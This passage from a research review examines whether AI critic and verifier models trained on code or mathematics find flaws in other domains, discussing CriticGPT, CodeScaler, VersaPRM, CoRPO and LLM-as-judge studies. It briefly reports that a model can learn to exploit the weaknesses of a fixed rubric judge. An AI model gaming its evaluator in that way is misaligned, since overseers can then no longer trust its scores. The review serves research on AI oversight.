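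An appendix offers some evidence that training on code improves verdicts on mathematics, the best in the study. A code critic trained with a modified method scored 56.0 on code and 53.0 on mathematics after 200 training steps. The finished critic, apparently with the same settings, scored 65.5 and 61.7. Its mathematics score therefore rose by almost nine points while it trained only on code, nearly as much as its code score did.

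Some of that rise may have little to do with finding flaws, because a verdict counts as right only if the correct answer gets the higher rating, so ties count as wrong. For example, a critic that can tell the answers apart in 40% of pairs would score 40% if it rated the rest as ties, but about 70% if it guessed on them. A critic that learns to avoid ties when trained on code would carry that habit into mathematics and score higher there.

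The mathematics critic scored 47.0 on code, slightly below the 50 it would have scored by always picking one of the two programs at random. It may have failed to see which program was faulty, often given both programs the same rating, or preferred the wrong program on hard problems, where a faulty answer can look more convincing than a correct one. Here too, the average score does not distinguish between these failures, which would need different remedies.

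Garg and colleagues also report how often a critic was right in at least one of its 16 attempts. By that measure, the gap on code nearly closes, with the mathematics critic at 83.4% and the specialist at 87.8%. But someone tossing a coin 16 times would be right at least once on almost every pair, so a high score mostly means that a critic varies its verdicts, which is undesirable.

### Discouraging wrong verdicts

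The main purpose of the study was to improve the training method. In GRPO, the critic writes a group of replies to the same question, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average. When most of the group fails, a wrong reply can still be above average. In one example, the critic rated the correct program −1 and the faulty one 1, for a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so GRPO reinforced the reply for being 0.125 above it. In a batch from early in training, 18% of replies were wrong but reinforced in this way.

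The modified method, CoRPO, stops the average from counting as less than zero:

advantage = reward − max(0, group average)

In the example, the wrong verdict now has an advantage of −1, so training discourages it. With this change, the code critic's score on mathematics rose from 60.2 to 61.7, and the mathematics critic's score on code rose from 47.0 to 47.2. But each critic got worse in its own domain. The code critic's score on code fell from 67.1 to 65.5, and the mathematics critic's score on mathematics fell from 63.0 to 61.5.

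The researchers argue that GRPO rewards replies too generously when they are lucky or just less bad than the others, and so strengthens habits that suit only the training problems. CoRPO learns mostly by discouraging wrong verdicts, at least early on, which should leave the critic with a wider range of approaches. This is plausible, but the scores give little evidence either way. A gain of 1.5 points amounts to about two of the 157 pairs in the mathematics test, and a gain of 0.2 to less than one pair of programs. CoRPO also barely changes the difference between the two directions of transfer.

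### A critic rewarded for useful feedback

A critic can also learn from the results of its advice. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to code with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model uses this feedback to revise the program, and the critic earns a reward if the revised version passes all its tests. Unlike CriticGPT, CTRL needs no human ratings.

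Before reinforcement learning, the researchers ran each program and gave the critic the results as hints while it wrote a critique. They then trained it to write the same critiques without the hints. Most of the improvement in the critic's verdicts came from this preparation. Xie and colleagues measured the verdicts with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of complaints that are justified. For faulty programs, F1 rose from 34.2 in the untrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to 41.3 after the preparation and 45.0 after reinforcement learning. Averaged over faulty and sound programs, it rose from 61.2 to 68.6 and then to 69.1.

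Reinforcement learning made the critic's advice much more helpful to the model doing the revising, but hardly changed how well the critic told good programs from bad ones. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the share of programs that were correct after one revision rose from 8.4% to 11.8% during this stage. The share that were correct before the revision but incorrect after it fell from 3.0% to 0.9%.

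The researchers then tested the critic on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The critic reviewed each answer several times, and the answer it called correct more often counted as its choice. This is a good way to tell whether a critic has become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or has only become harsher, because a critic that is only harsher will reject both answers more often and its choice should change little.

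The critic chose correctly 64.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe this as comparable with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with better results on coding, and conclude that the critic's skill generalises beyond code. That conclusion needs a comparison in each category with Qwen2.5-Coder before it was trained as a critic, because a large model can already judge many mathematical answers without such training, and an improvement on the coding pairs alone would raise the overall score. The 64.3% therefore shows that the critic is usable outside code, but not that training on code made it better there.

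Even within code, the gain from training the critic did not reliably carry over from one set of programming problems to another. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one round of feedback from the trained critic left 23.0% correct on CodeContests, compared with 20.2% for feedback from the untrained model. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 33.4% for the trained critic and 35.4% for the untrained model. These differences are small, and they concern the usefulness of feedback rather than the accuracy of verdicts.

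### Better judging and better solving

Other researchers train a model to judge and then test whether it solves problems better. These tests don't measure whether judging skill transfers, though their results are easy to mistake for evidence that it does.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained small Qwen3 models to write programs, but replaced a fifth of the exercises with judging whether a given program was correct. They then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark. The untrained model averaged 46.7, a model trained only to write programs averaged 48.8, and the model also trained to judge them averaged 52.8. Both trained models learned from the same set of programming problems, so the extra four points probably come from the judging. The researchers conclude that training on critiques improves reasoning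 and critique abilities that transfer to a broad range of tasks.

The puzzle results support the part of the claim about reasoning, because the model had to solve the puzzles, not find flaws in other solutions. Even on code, using the model's verdicts to choose its answers did not improve its score. For each LiveCodeBench problem, Ruan and colleagues had the model write ten programs, judge each one 64 times and submit the one it had approved most often. Such a test can miss a modest improvement in judging, for example when all ten programs contain the same mistake, but it does not support the claim that the model had become a better critic.

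Their labels may have been part of the problem. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, to allow for tests that ran too slowly. A model trained on such labels can be rewarded for approving a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones, where many bugs are.

Li and colleagues cited the second study, *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026), as direct confirmation that judges trained on correct-or-incorrect labels carry over to other domains. *JudgeRLVR* aimed instead to make a model better at solving problems by first teaching it to judge solutions. The study used 113,000 mathematical problems and a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model. All the training in the next table was on mathematics, and every score measures how well the model solved problems or carried out tasks.

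| Test | Before this training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Trained to judge, then to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of five tests) | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| Programming | 57.4 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 63.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Following instructions | 80.6 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| General knowledge | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 84.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 |

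Learning to judge mathematics raised the model's programming score by 4 points, while learning to solve mathematics raised it by less than one point. Outside mathematics, training on judging alone brought nearly all the benefit of the full method. The model also got better at following instructions, which is especially hard to explain by mathematical knowledge. Perhaps practice in checking answers against questions makes a model attend more closely to requests.

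But Duo and colleagues don't report how accurate the model's verdicts are, in mathematics or anywhere else. Their work confirms that training a model to judge has effects outside the training domain, but not the claim Li and colleagues cite it for, because a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at judging solutions. A model asked whether 42 is the right answer to a mathematical problem can solve the problem and compare answers, so training it to judge also gives it practice in solving. It may learn to reason more clearly or to check its own steps as it writes. Either would help it write a program, but it might still approve a program by someone else that contains a plausible-looking bug.

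In Duo and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model trained only to judge scored 3.9 points below the one that went on to practise solving. They concluded that judging well does not reliably lead to solving well. Ruan and colleagues found something similar in code. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained only to judge, averaged 44.5 on programming tests, slightly below the 44.8 it scored before that training. If skill at judging does not reliably improve solving within one domain, a gain in solving in another domain is a poor measure of how far skill at judging has spread.

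### Borrowed critiques

Another experiment gives useful evidence about the flaws themselves, although it didn't involve training a critic. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini label the type of failure and write a critique of each answer. When a large model faced a new question, they included up to five of these critiques in its prompt as warnings. They also tested critiques from the wrong domain, using those from science questions to help with mathematics and the reverse.

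| Material in the prompt | Score on mathematics | Score on science |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no critiques | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Critiques from mathematics | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| Critiques from science | 58.4 | 74.4 |
| Critiques from both | 59.5 | 74.1 |

Here a comparison without critiques is available, so we can calculate a figure like the transfer ratio. Critiques from science raised mathematics scores by 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for critiques from mathematics, a ratio of 0.62. Critiques from mathematics raised science scores by 4.0 points, compared with 5.8 for critiques from science, a ratio of 0.69. Transfer looks about equal in the two directions, unlike transfer between code and mathematics.

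Some of this benefit may come from having any critiques in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the failure labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the mistakes the model was likely to make, the model still averaged 57.3 on the two mathematics tests. Measured from that baseline, critiques from science added 1.1 of a possible 2.4 points, and the ratio falls to 0.46. The 1.3-point difference between the two sources of critiques could also be chance, because one of the tests is so short that the researchers put the uncertainty on its score at 4.6 points either way.

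Wu and colleagues suggest that incorrect assumptions, missing constraints and skipped logical steps are common to both domains, and that the transfer came from critiques of these failures. They think a misapplied formula or a confusion between two scientific concepts needs critiques from the same field. They infer this from the overall pattern of scores, not from separate results for each type of failure. Still, the shared-procedure view predicts this division, since a model can check for missing constraints in any subject but can't use a warning about a chemical formula in algebra.

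### What would settle the asymmetry

This leaves the gap between Garg and colleagues' two critics unexplained. One possible cause is how the researchers labelled the answers. A mathematical solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, so a critic could earn rewards by solving the problem and comparing final answers, without reading the steps. This shortcut doesn't work for code, because two correct programs may look nothing alike, so the critic has to work out what each program does with awkward inputs. The gap would make sense if the code critic learned to trace steps, which it could also do for a calculation, while the mathematics critic learned to compare final answers, which a pair of programs doesn't provide.

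If this explanation is right, a critic trained on proofs should do better on code than one trained on problems with numerical answers, because in a proof the conclusion is known in advance and only the steps can be wrong.

Differences in the two critics' training might also have contributed to the 20-point gap. The code critic saw about 40% more examples and could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per reply, against 8,192 for the mathematics critic. A critic trained to finish in half the space may stop too early when it has to trace a long program. The two training runs also used different numbers of replies per question and different batch sizes.

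Difficulty could also matter. Garg and colleagues describe mathematics as the easier domain in their experiment. Perhaps practice on hard problems helps with easier ones whatever the subject, in which case hard mathematics would transfer to easy code just as well.

In a better experiment, researchers would first test the model on both domains before any critic training. They would then train several critics on each domain, with equal numbers of examples, equal limits on length and problems of matched difficulty. They would publish the individual ratings so that readers could separate ties from wrong choices and calculate discrimination. They would also test how well each critic solves the problems before and after training, to see whether its verdicts improve by more than any gain in solving would explain.

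The experiment also needs a critic that learns only the format. Researchers could train it to rate pairs in which one answer is obvious nonsense, which would teach it to avoid ties and format its ratings correctly, but not to find subtle flaws. If this critic improved as much on mathematics as the one trained on real code, the apparent transfer from code would come mostly from learning the format. If it improved much less, and the mathematics critic still lagged on code under equal conditions, the asymmetry would be real, and training on code would be the better starting point for a critic that has to work in both domains.

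## Whether critics trained on code find flaws in prose, factual claims and advice

Code and mathematics are both verifiable domains. The best-known claim that a critic's skill also transfers to open-ended work comes from OpenAI's CriticGPT research, published in June 2024.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The model, called CriticGPT, quotes passages from an answer and comments on each one. In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, so it checks whether the file's path begins with that name. A file in a folder called /safedir2 would also pass, and CriticGPT objected that users could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name.

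Most of the training data contained planted flaws. Contractors edited a subtle bug into an answer that ChatGPT had written, then explained the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it reported the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. They also gave each an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings, then used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

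Planting the bugs was expensive, but it made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and agreed more when they had a description of a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding errors ChatGPT had made on its own.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the errors were ones ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the critic training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

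Recall came at the price of false alarms, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. The researchers dealt with this by making the trade adjustable. Their search procedure forces the critic to quote and comment on further passages, collects 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

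A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. This is much like lowering the threshold for reporting a flaw, and doesn't by itself make the critic better at telling real flaws from false ones. The evidence that training did make it better comes from a comparison with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. On natural errors, CriticGPT without the search procedure found more of the real problems, and a larger share of its claims were true. It made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT, which had far more training, but it was also less thorough. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms.

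Even within code, the critic's skill was uneven. It learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On hard competition problems, an early critic did not significantly help contractors pick which of two programs passed the tests. If training on one collection of bugs teaches a critic to ignore other kinds of bug, the critic may also miss flaws in essays.

### CriticGPT on answers rated flawless

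McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, mostly from tasks that did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater lowered the ratings of answers first called flawless by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

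The 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general, but the 24% applies only to those the critic had flagged. Suppose an unaided second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 flawless-rated answers. If the critic flags 250 and reviewers confirm 24% of them, that also makes 60, so the critic may have found only the same bad answers the second rater would have. If it flags all 1,000, reviewers confirm 240, and the critic has exposed many flaws that unaided raters miss. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many answers the critic flagged.

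Reading the critique may also have changed the reviewers' verdicts. A specific objection may help a reviewer notice a real mistake by directing them to the right passage, but they may also accept a plausible objection that is wrong. To separate these effects, researchers could have some reviewers rate the flagged answers without the critiques and show others critiques with invented flaws.

The 24% covers both code and other answers, and "mostly not code" could still include a lot of code. If 30% of the flagged answers were code and reviewers confirmed 59% of those, the overall rate would be 24% even if they confirmed only 9% of the rest. The other 76% of flagged answers are also a concern. Some of the critic's objections to them may have been correct but minor, but at worst about three in four flags were false alarms.

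These results don't show what the critic gained from code. A GPT-4 model can criticise a letter or a summary without any training as a critic, and the researchers did not run such a model on the same answers. CriticGPT's training also wasn't purely about code. Its reward model learned from all the critique ratings and from as much general ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed, so preferences about ordinary answers could have influenced the critic through its rewards. Reviewers confirmed more problems, and met fewer invented ones, when they started with the critiques the reward model scored highest, but this result doesn't show what the critic gained from code either. CriticGPT is evidently somewhat useful outside code, but it might have been just as useful there without training on planted bugs.

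### A general judge with extra training on code

A later study has the comparison that is missing here. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, took Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that already scored answers of all kinds, and trained it further on nothing but code. They had a small model attempt 24,000 programming problems and collected 52,574 pairs of programs, in which one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. The reward model gives each program a score r, and training raised the probability it assigned to the correct choice:

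P(correct program preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_correct − r_faulty))

They then tested the model on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

| Part of the test | Before code training | After code training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 | +2.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.9 | +4.9 |
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 | +3.3 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 | −0.1 |

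The chat score rose by nearly three quarters as much as the code score, while the safety score had little room to improve. The model compares two answers in this test, so greater harshness alone cannot explain the rise in the chat score. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a model's judgement in general.

The study does not establish what the model learned. About 30% of the original pairs had counterparts in which the rejected program was a solution to a different problem. These teach a model to check that an answer fits its question, which would help with chat but has little to do with finding bugs. Across all four parts of RM-Bench, the score rose by 4.8 points on hard items, which pair a plainly written good answer with a more elaborate bad one, and by only 0.7 on easy items. Training on programs that pass or fail tests gives a model no reason to favour elaborate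 answers, so it may have weakened an existing bias towards them instead of adding a new skill. However, easy items had less room for improvement, and the study does not break down the hard scores by domain.

The results also lack a comparison with the same amount of extra training on chat. Without it, we can't calculate a transfer ratio, and some of the gain might have come from further training on clean labels of any kind. Still, this is the best evidence that training on code can improve a judge's verdicts on open-ended work. The judge could already assess chat fairly well, so this is weak evidence about a critic that has only ever seen code. The 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM, a reward model built for code, scored only 66.7 on the chat part, but it started from a different model, and the results don't include its score before training.

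### Mathematics verifiers in law, biology and history

Researchers have tested verifiers trained on mathematics across many more subjects. Most are process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, with up to 150 questions per field.

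A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The simplest way to choose among them is a majority vote. A verifier can improve on this by weighting each vote by the lowest score it gave to any step in that solution. Suppose three solutions end in answer B, with lowest scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in C, with 0.9 and 0.8. B wins the majority vote, but C wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.7. If the verifier's scores are unrelated to which solutions are right, weighting should not improve on the majority vote, on average.

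The next table gives the gain over the majority vote, in percentage points, for two of the mathematics verifiers and for VersaPRM. The researchers made VersaPRM by training the second verifier, LlamaPRM800K, on labelled solutions from all 14 fields.

| Field | Majority vote | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
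| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The mathematics verifiers helped in physics and chemistry, where much of the work is calculation, but barely helped in law, philosophy or history. A gain of 0.4 points in law is about half a question out of 145, whereas VersaPRM's gain is about eleven questions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that verifiers trained on mathematics generalise poorly.

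Dividing LlamaPRM800K's gain by VersaPRM's gives a rough version of the transfer ratio. It is 0.12 in law, but only 0.46 even in mathematics, the subject LlamaPRM800K was trained on. So some of VersaPRM's advantage must come from something other than new subjects, such as practice with multiple-choice questions or with the typical mistakes of the Llama model that wrote the solutions. To check this, the researchers trained two more verifiers on equal amounts of the new data, one on the mathematics questions alone and the other on a random mixture. The verifier trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so familiarity with the format cannot explain the whole advantage.

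Zeng and colleagues also trained a verifier on the 14 fields starting from an ordinary Llama model, with no earlier training as a mathematics verifier. It did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics and about as well in the other fields. VersaPRM's earlier training in mathematics therefore gave it no visible advantage in law or biology once it had examples from those fields. It may have learned something general from mathematics that it then learned again from the new examples, but a developer who has such examples gains little from the earlier training.

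Lack of subject knowledge seems to be part of the problem. A verifier built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained less from training on the 14 fields than one built on Llama, and the researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. Both the subject-knowledge view and the shared-procedure view predict this result.

These tests are also less open-ended than the names of the fields suggest, because every question has ten options and a known answer. The labels for the new fields depended on those answers. A larger Llama model was given the correct answer to each question and marked the first bad step in each solution. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its labels on solutions it had marked as correct. Without the answer and the detailed definitions of a good and a bad step, agreement fell to 7%. There would be no known answer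 to give the labelling model for a legal opinion or a letter of advice.

### Which kind of verifier copes best

In mathematics, verifiers that score every step tend to beat those that give the whole solution one score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, but found that the two types did equally well across the same 14 fields. The most reliable verifiers wrote out an analysis before giving a single verdict.

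The researchers trace part of the change to step verifiers learning to treat every step after an error as wrong. That assumption suits short calculations, but models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. In a set of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step, 15.3% of the cases contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer, and step verifiers did especially badly on these. Longer solutions also give a verifier more chances to reject a sound step, and solutions in the 14-field test tended to be longer. When a critic applies its skill in a new field, it can therefore also bring the habit of stopping at the first error.

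Lee and colleagues also trained separate verifiers for each field. Compared with versions trained on all 14 fields, single-field verifiers that produced only a score did much worse, while those that wrote an analysis did only slightly worse and sometimes better. This suggests that verifiers that write an analysis depend less on training in other fields, perhaps because they can draw on what the underlying model already knows. However, each single-field verifier was tested only on questions from its own field, so the experiment does not show how well a verifier trained on law would do in biology.

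Developers have largely responded by training verifiers on more kinds of tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes step verifiers as a method that developed in mathematics, and lists several newer systems whose verifiers are trained on verifiable and open-ended tasks together. This is sensible engineering, but it makes transfer harder to study, because testing a verifier trained on both kinds of task doesn't reveal how it would have performed if trained on only one.

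### Judges that fail outside their training tasks

Narrow training can also make a model a worse judge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that other groups had trained to grade chatbot answers. Each did well on its own test, sometimes better than GPT-4. Their training covered general instructions, not just code, so the study tests how far a judge can move from its training task and still grade well.

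A change in the form of the task was enough to make Prometheus and JudgeLM, two models trained to judge answers, perform worse. Prometheus was trained to grade one answer at a time, and its grades correlated at 0.86 with the reference grades on its own test. JudgeLM was trained to compare two answers, and its grades on the same test correlated at only 0.40. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers on JudgeLM's test, it was right 25% of the time. This rose to 54% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. GPT-4 scored 84%.

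Huang and colleagues also asked two of the judges to find factual errors in question answering, summaries and dialogue. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge was right.

| Judge | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Auto-J | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

Random guessing would score 50. More tellingly, changing the instructions hardly affected the results. Auto-J scored 58.3 on question answering when prompted to look for factual errors, and 59.6 with its usual prompt for grading overall quality. It had apparently stopped responding to what the user wanted checked. On pairs designed so that the wrong answer was longer or better written, all four judges usually chose it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the training had turned a general language model into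 a classifier for one task.

Comparing the judges with GPT-4 exaggerates the damage from their training, because GPT-4 is a much stronger model. The scores of the underlying Llama and Vicuna models before they were trained as judges would have shown how much ability they lost. These models also date from 2023, and current ones may not have the same weaknesses.

CodeScaler shows that narrow training need not have this effect. But Zhu and colleagues used a low learning rate, which changes a model gently, and their reward model scored answers both before and after training. Huang and colleagues found some of the largest failures when the task changed. A critic trained to report bugs in Python may likewise do better at scoring an essay than at following a request to check only its sources, and a test that keeps the format fixed would not detect this difference.

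### From open-ended training to mathematics and code

All these studies start from a narrow or verifiable domain. *Where and What to Reward?* also tests transfer in the opposite direction, although it trains models to answer questions, not to criticise answers. The researchers trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a mechanical verifier or from a reward model that was not given correct answers.

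| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, with reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat raised mathematics scores by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training on mathematics with a verifier, a transfer ratio of 0.93. From mathematics to chat, the ratio was 0.45 on one test of conversation and 0.71 on the other. Using the reward model instead of the verifier on the mathematics problems raised these ratios only to 0.53 and 0.74, so most of the gap comes from the prompts and little from the kind of reward. The pattern held with a model twice the size, and the chat-trained model still did better in conversation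 when a second LLM judge scored the replies.

Breadth may partly explain the asymmetry. The chat requests covered many subjects, while the mathematics problems were all competition questions, and broad training might transfer better whether or not it is open-ended. A model trained with the reward model on questions from many academic fields scored 47.8 on AlpacaEval 2, between the 34.3 for mathematics and the 61.2 for chat, which supports this explanation. But the academic questions also allow a wider range of good answers than competition problems do, so it is hard to separate the effects of breadth and openness.

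The result is at best indirect evidence about critics, but the reward model's performance is more relevant. Although it had learned from human preferences, it worked almost as well as the mechanical verifier for training a model in mathematics. A broadly trained judge can therefore be good enough to train a model in a verifiable domain. If critics follow the same pattern, developers who train them on code and hope they can judge conversation are attempting the harder direction of transfer.

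### Prose

I found no study in which researchers trained a critic on code and then counted the flaws it found in essays, stories or reports. The answers rated flawless that CriticGPT reviewed must have included some prose, but McAleese and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

Current work on judging prose tends to give the judge its standards directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in creative writing using a judge that compares drafts against a list of written criteria (a rubric). They changed the criteria during training because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a judge whose rubric stays the same. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This result measures the writing model's improvement, and nobody had trained the judge on code to see whether it would apply the rubric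 better.

OpenAI's method of planting flaws would work for some kinds of prose. McAleese and colleagues chose it because they wanted a method for open-ended tasks that can't be checked mechanically. An editor could change a character's age between chapters, or delete the only evidence for a claim in an essay, and two raters could then agree on whether a critic had noticed. A dull opening is much harder to plant, because readers may not agree that it is a flaw. A code-trained critic could therefore do well at finding inconsistencies and missing evidence and still be a poor editor.

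### Factual claims

CodeScaler comes closest to a direct test here. *RLBFF* (2025), a study of reward models, gives "accuracy of facts" as the principle for judging the chat part of RM-Bench. The rise from 80.6 to 83.0 on that part therefore probably means that the model got better at preferring the answer with the correct facts. Programming problems could hardly have taught it those facts. More likely, it used its existing knowledge better or was less influenced by style.

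The mathematics verifiers' tiny gains in history seem to conflict with CodeScaler's results, but those verifiers were trained to judge only mathematics, whereas CodeScaler was first trained to judge many kinds of answers. Perhaps training in a verifiable domain improves a model's judgement of facts only if the model has already had some training in judging them. This is only a guess, because the two studies also measure different things: one measures a choice between two answers, and the other a weighted vote among sixteen solutions.

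*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a factuality section that measures whether a reward model detects made-up claims and other basic errors. Scoring the Skywork model on it before and after the code training would be easy and would better test whether the gain on RM-Bench holds up. The search for this report found no such result.

### Advice

Searches also found no study of whether training critics on code helps them find flaws in advice. The closest evidence is Zeng and colleagues' results on health questions, where the five mathematics verifiers ranged from 0.4 points worse than a majority vote to 1.1 points better, and VersaPRM gained 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues also tested verifiers on medical and legal exams, but those verifiers had already been trained on health and law.

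Exam questions leave out much of what makes advice hard to check. A medical exam question states the relevant facts about the patient and includes the right answer among the options. Someone who asks about treating a cold may not mention the cold remedy sachets they have at home, and the worst flaw in the reply may be a missing warning about combining them with other products that contain paracetamol. A verifier that scores each step has no step to mark down for an omission. Code reviewers do look for missing cases, so this habit might carry over to checking advice, provided the critic knows that the sachets contain paracetamol.

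Rubrics can supply that kind of knowledge. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Motwani and colleagues' method improved the answering model's score by 14.6% over the original model. A rubric for the cold remedy could include a warning about taking paracetamol twice, so that any judge that reads carefully can spot when an answer omits it. Researchers could give the same rubrics to a code-trained critic and to the model it was trained from. If the code-trained critic found more of the omissions without raising more false alarms, its training on code would have helped it check advice, even though it needed the rubrics to know what good advice contains.

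## Whether models that judge well in one field judge well in others

Many LLM judges have had no training as critics. Developers simply prompt a general-purpose model to judge the work. If the model judges code well, they may hope it will judge medical answers well too. Whether it does is a question of how judging skill correlates across fields, rather than whether training in one field improves judgment in another.

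### Separating judging skill from overall ability

Stronger models do better at most tasks, so under all three views of critical skill we should expect scores in different fields to be correlated across models. Researchers have to hold overall ability constant to find out whether two kinds of judging share anything beyond it.

Partial correlation is the standard way to do this. It measures how far two scores still rise and fall together among models of equal overall ability:

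partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here r_xy is the correlation between scores in the two fields, and r_xz and r_yz are the correlations of each score with overall ability. Suppose that scores for judging code and judging advice correlate at 0.66, and that each correlates at 0.8 with overall ability. The partial correlation is then 0.02 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.06, so the two scores are almost uncorrelated once overall ability is held constant. If each score correlated at only 0.5 with overall ability, the partial correlation would be 0.55, and the two kinds of judging would have a lot in common beyond overall ability.

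Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) studied document reading, not judging, but their results in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* show how differences in general model quality can make separate skills look like one. They tested 45 models on 13 tasks, such as transcribing a page, summarising it and answering questions about a table. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.09 after the researchers controlled for general model quality. Closely related tasks stayed correlated, while models that were good at transcription for their overall level tended to be worse at extracting meaning.

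If researchers define overall ability as a model's average score across judging tests, that average will include any general skill at finding flaws, and the method will subtract that skill too. The leftover scores must also sum to zero across tests, so 13 equally variable tests of unrelated skills would have an average partial correlation of about −0.08 rather than zero. A better control for studies of judges would be a separate measure, such as how well each model solves problems in the same fields. Researchers also need dozens of models, and most studies of judges have far fewer.

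### The same five models on code, medicine, law and Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers the most varied comparison. It contains five collections of sound and flawed work, with expert notes on the flaws.

The method for creating flaws varied by subject. For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted an error into expert-written solutions, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. For graduate-level science, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and specialists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors subtler, much as OpenAI's contractors had planted bugs for CriticGPT. For code, GPT-4 added a bug to a working program, and the researchers kept only bugs that tests confirmed and that GPT-4 then failed to spot. One of the code problems asks for the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, and the flawed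 solution skips a mountain if it is exactly as tall as the one before.

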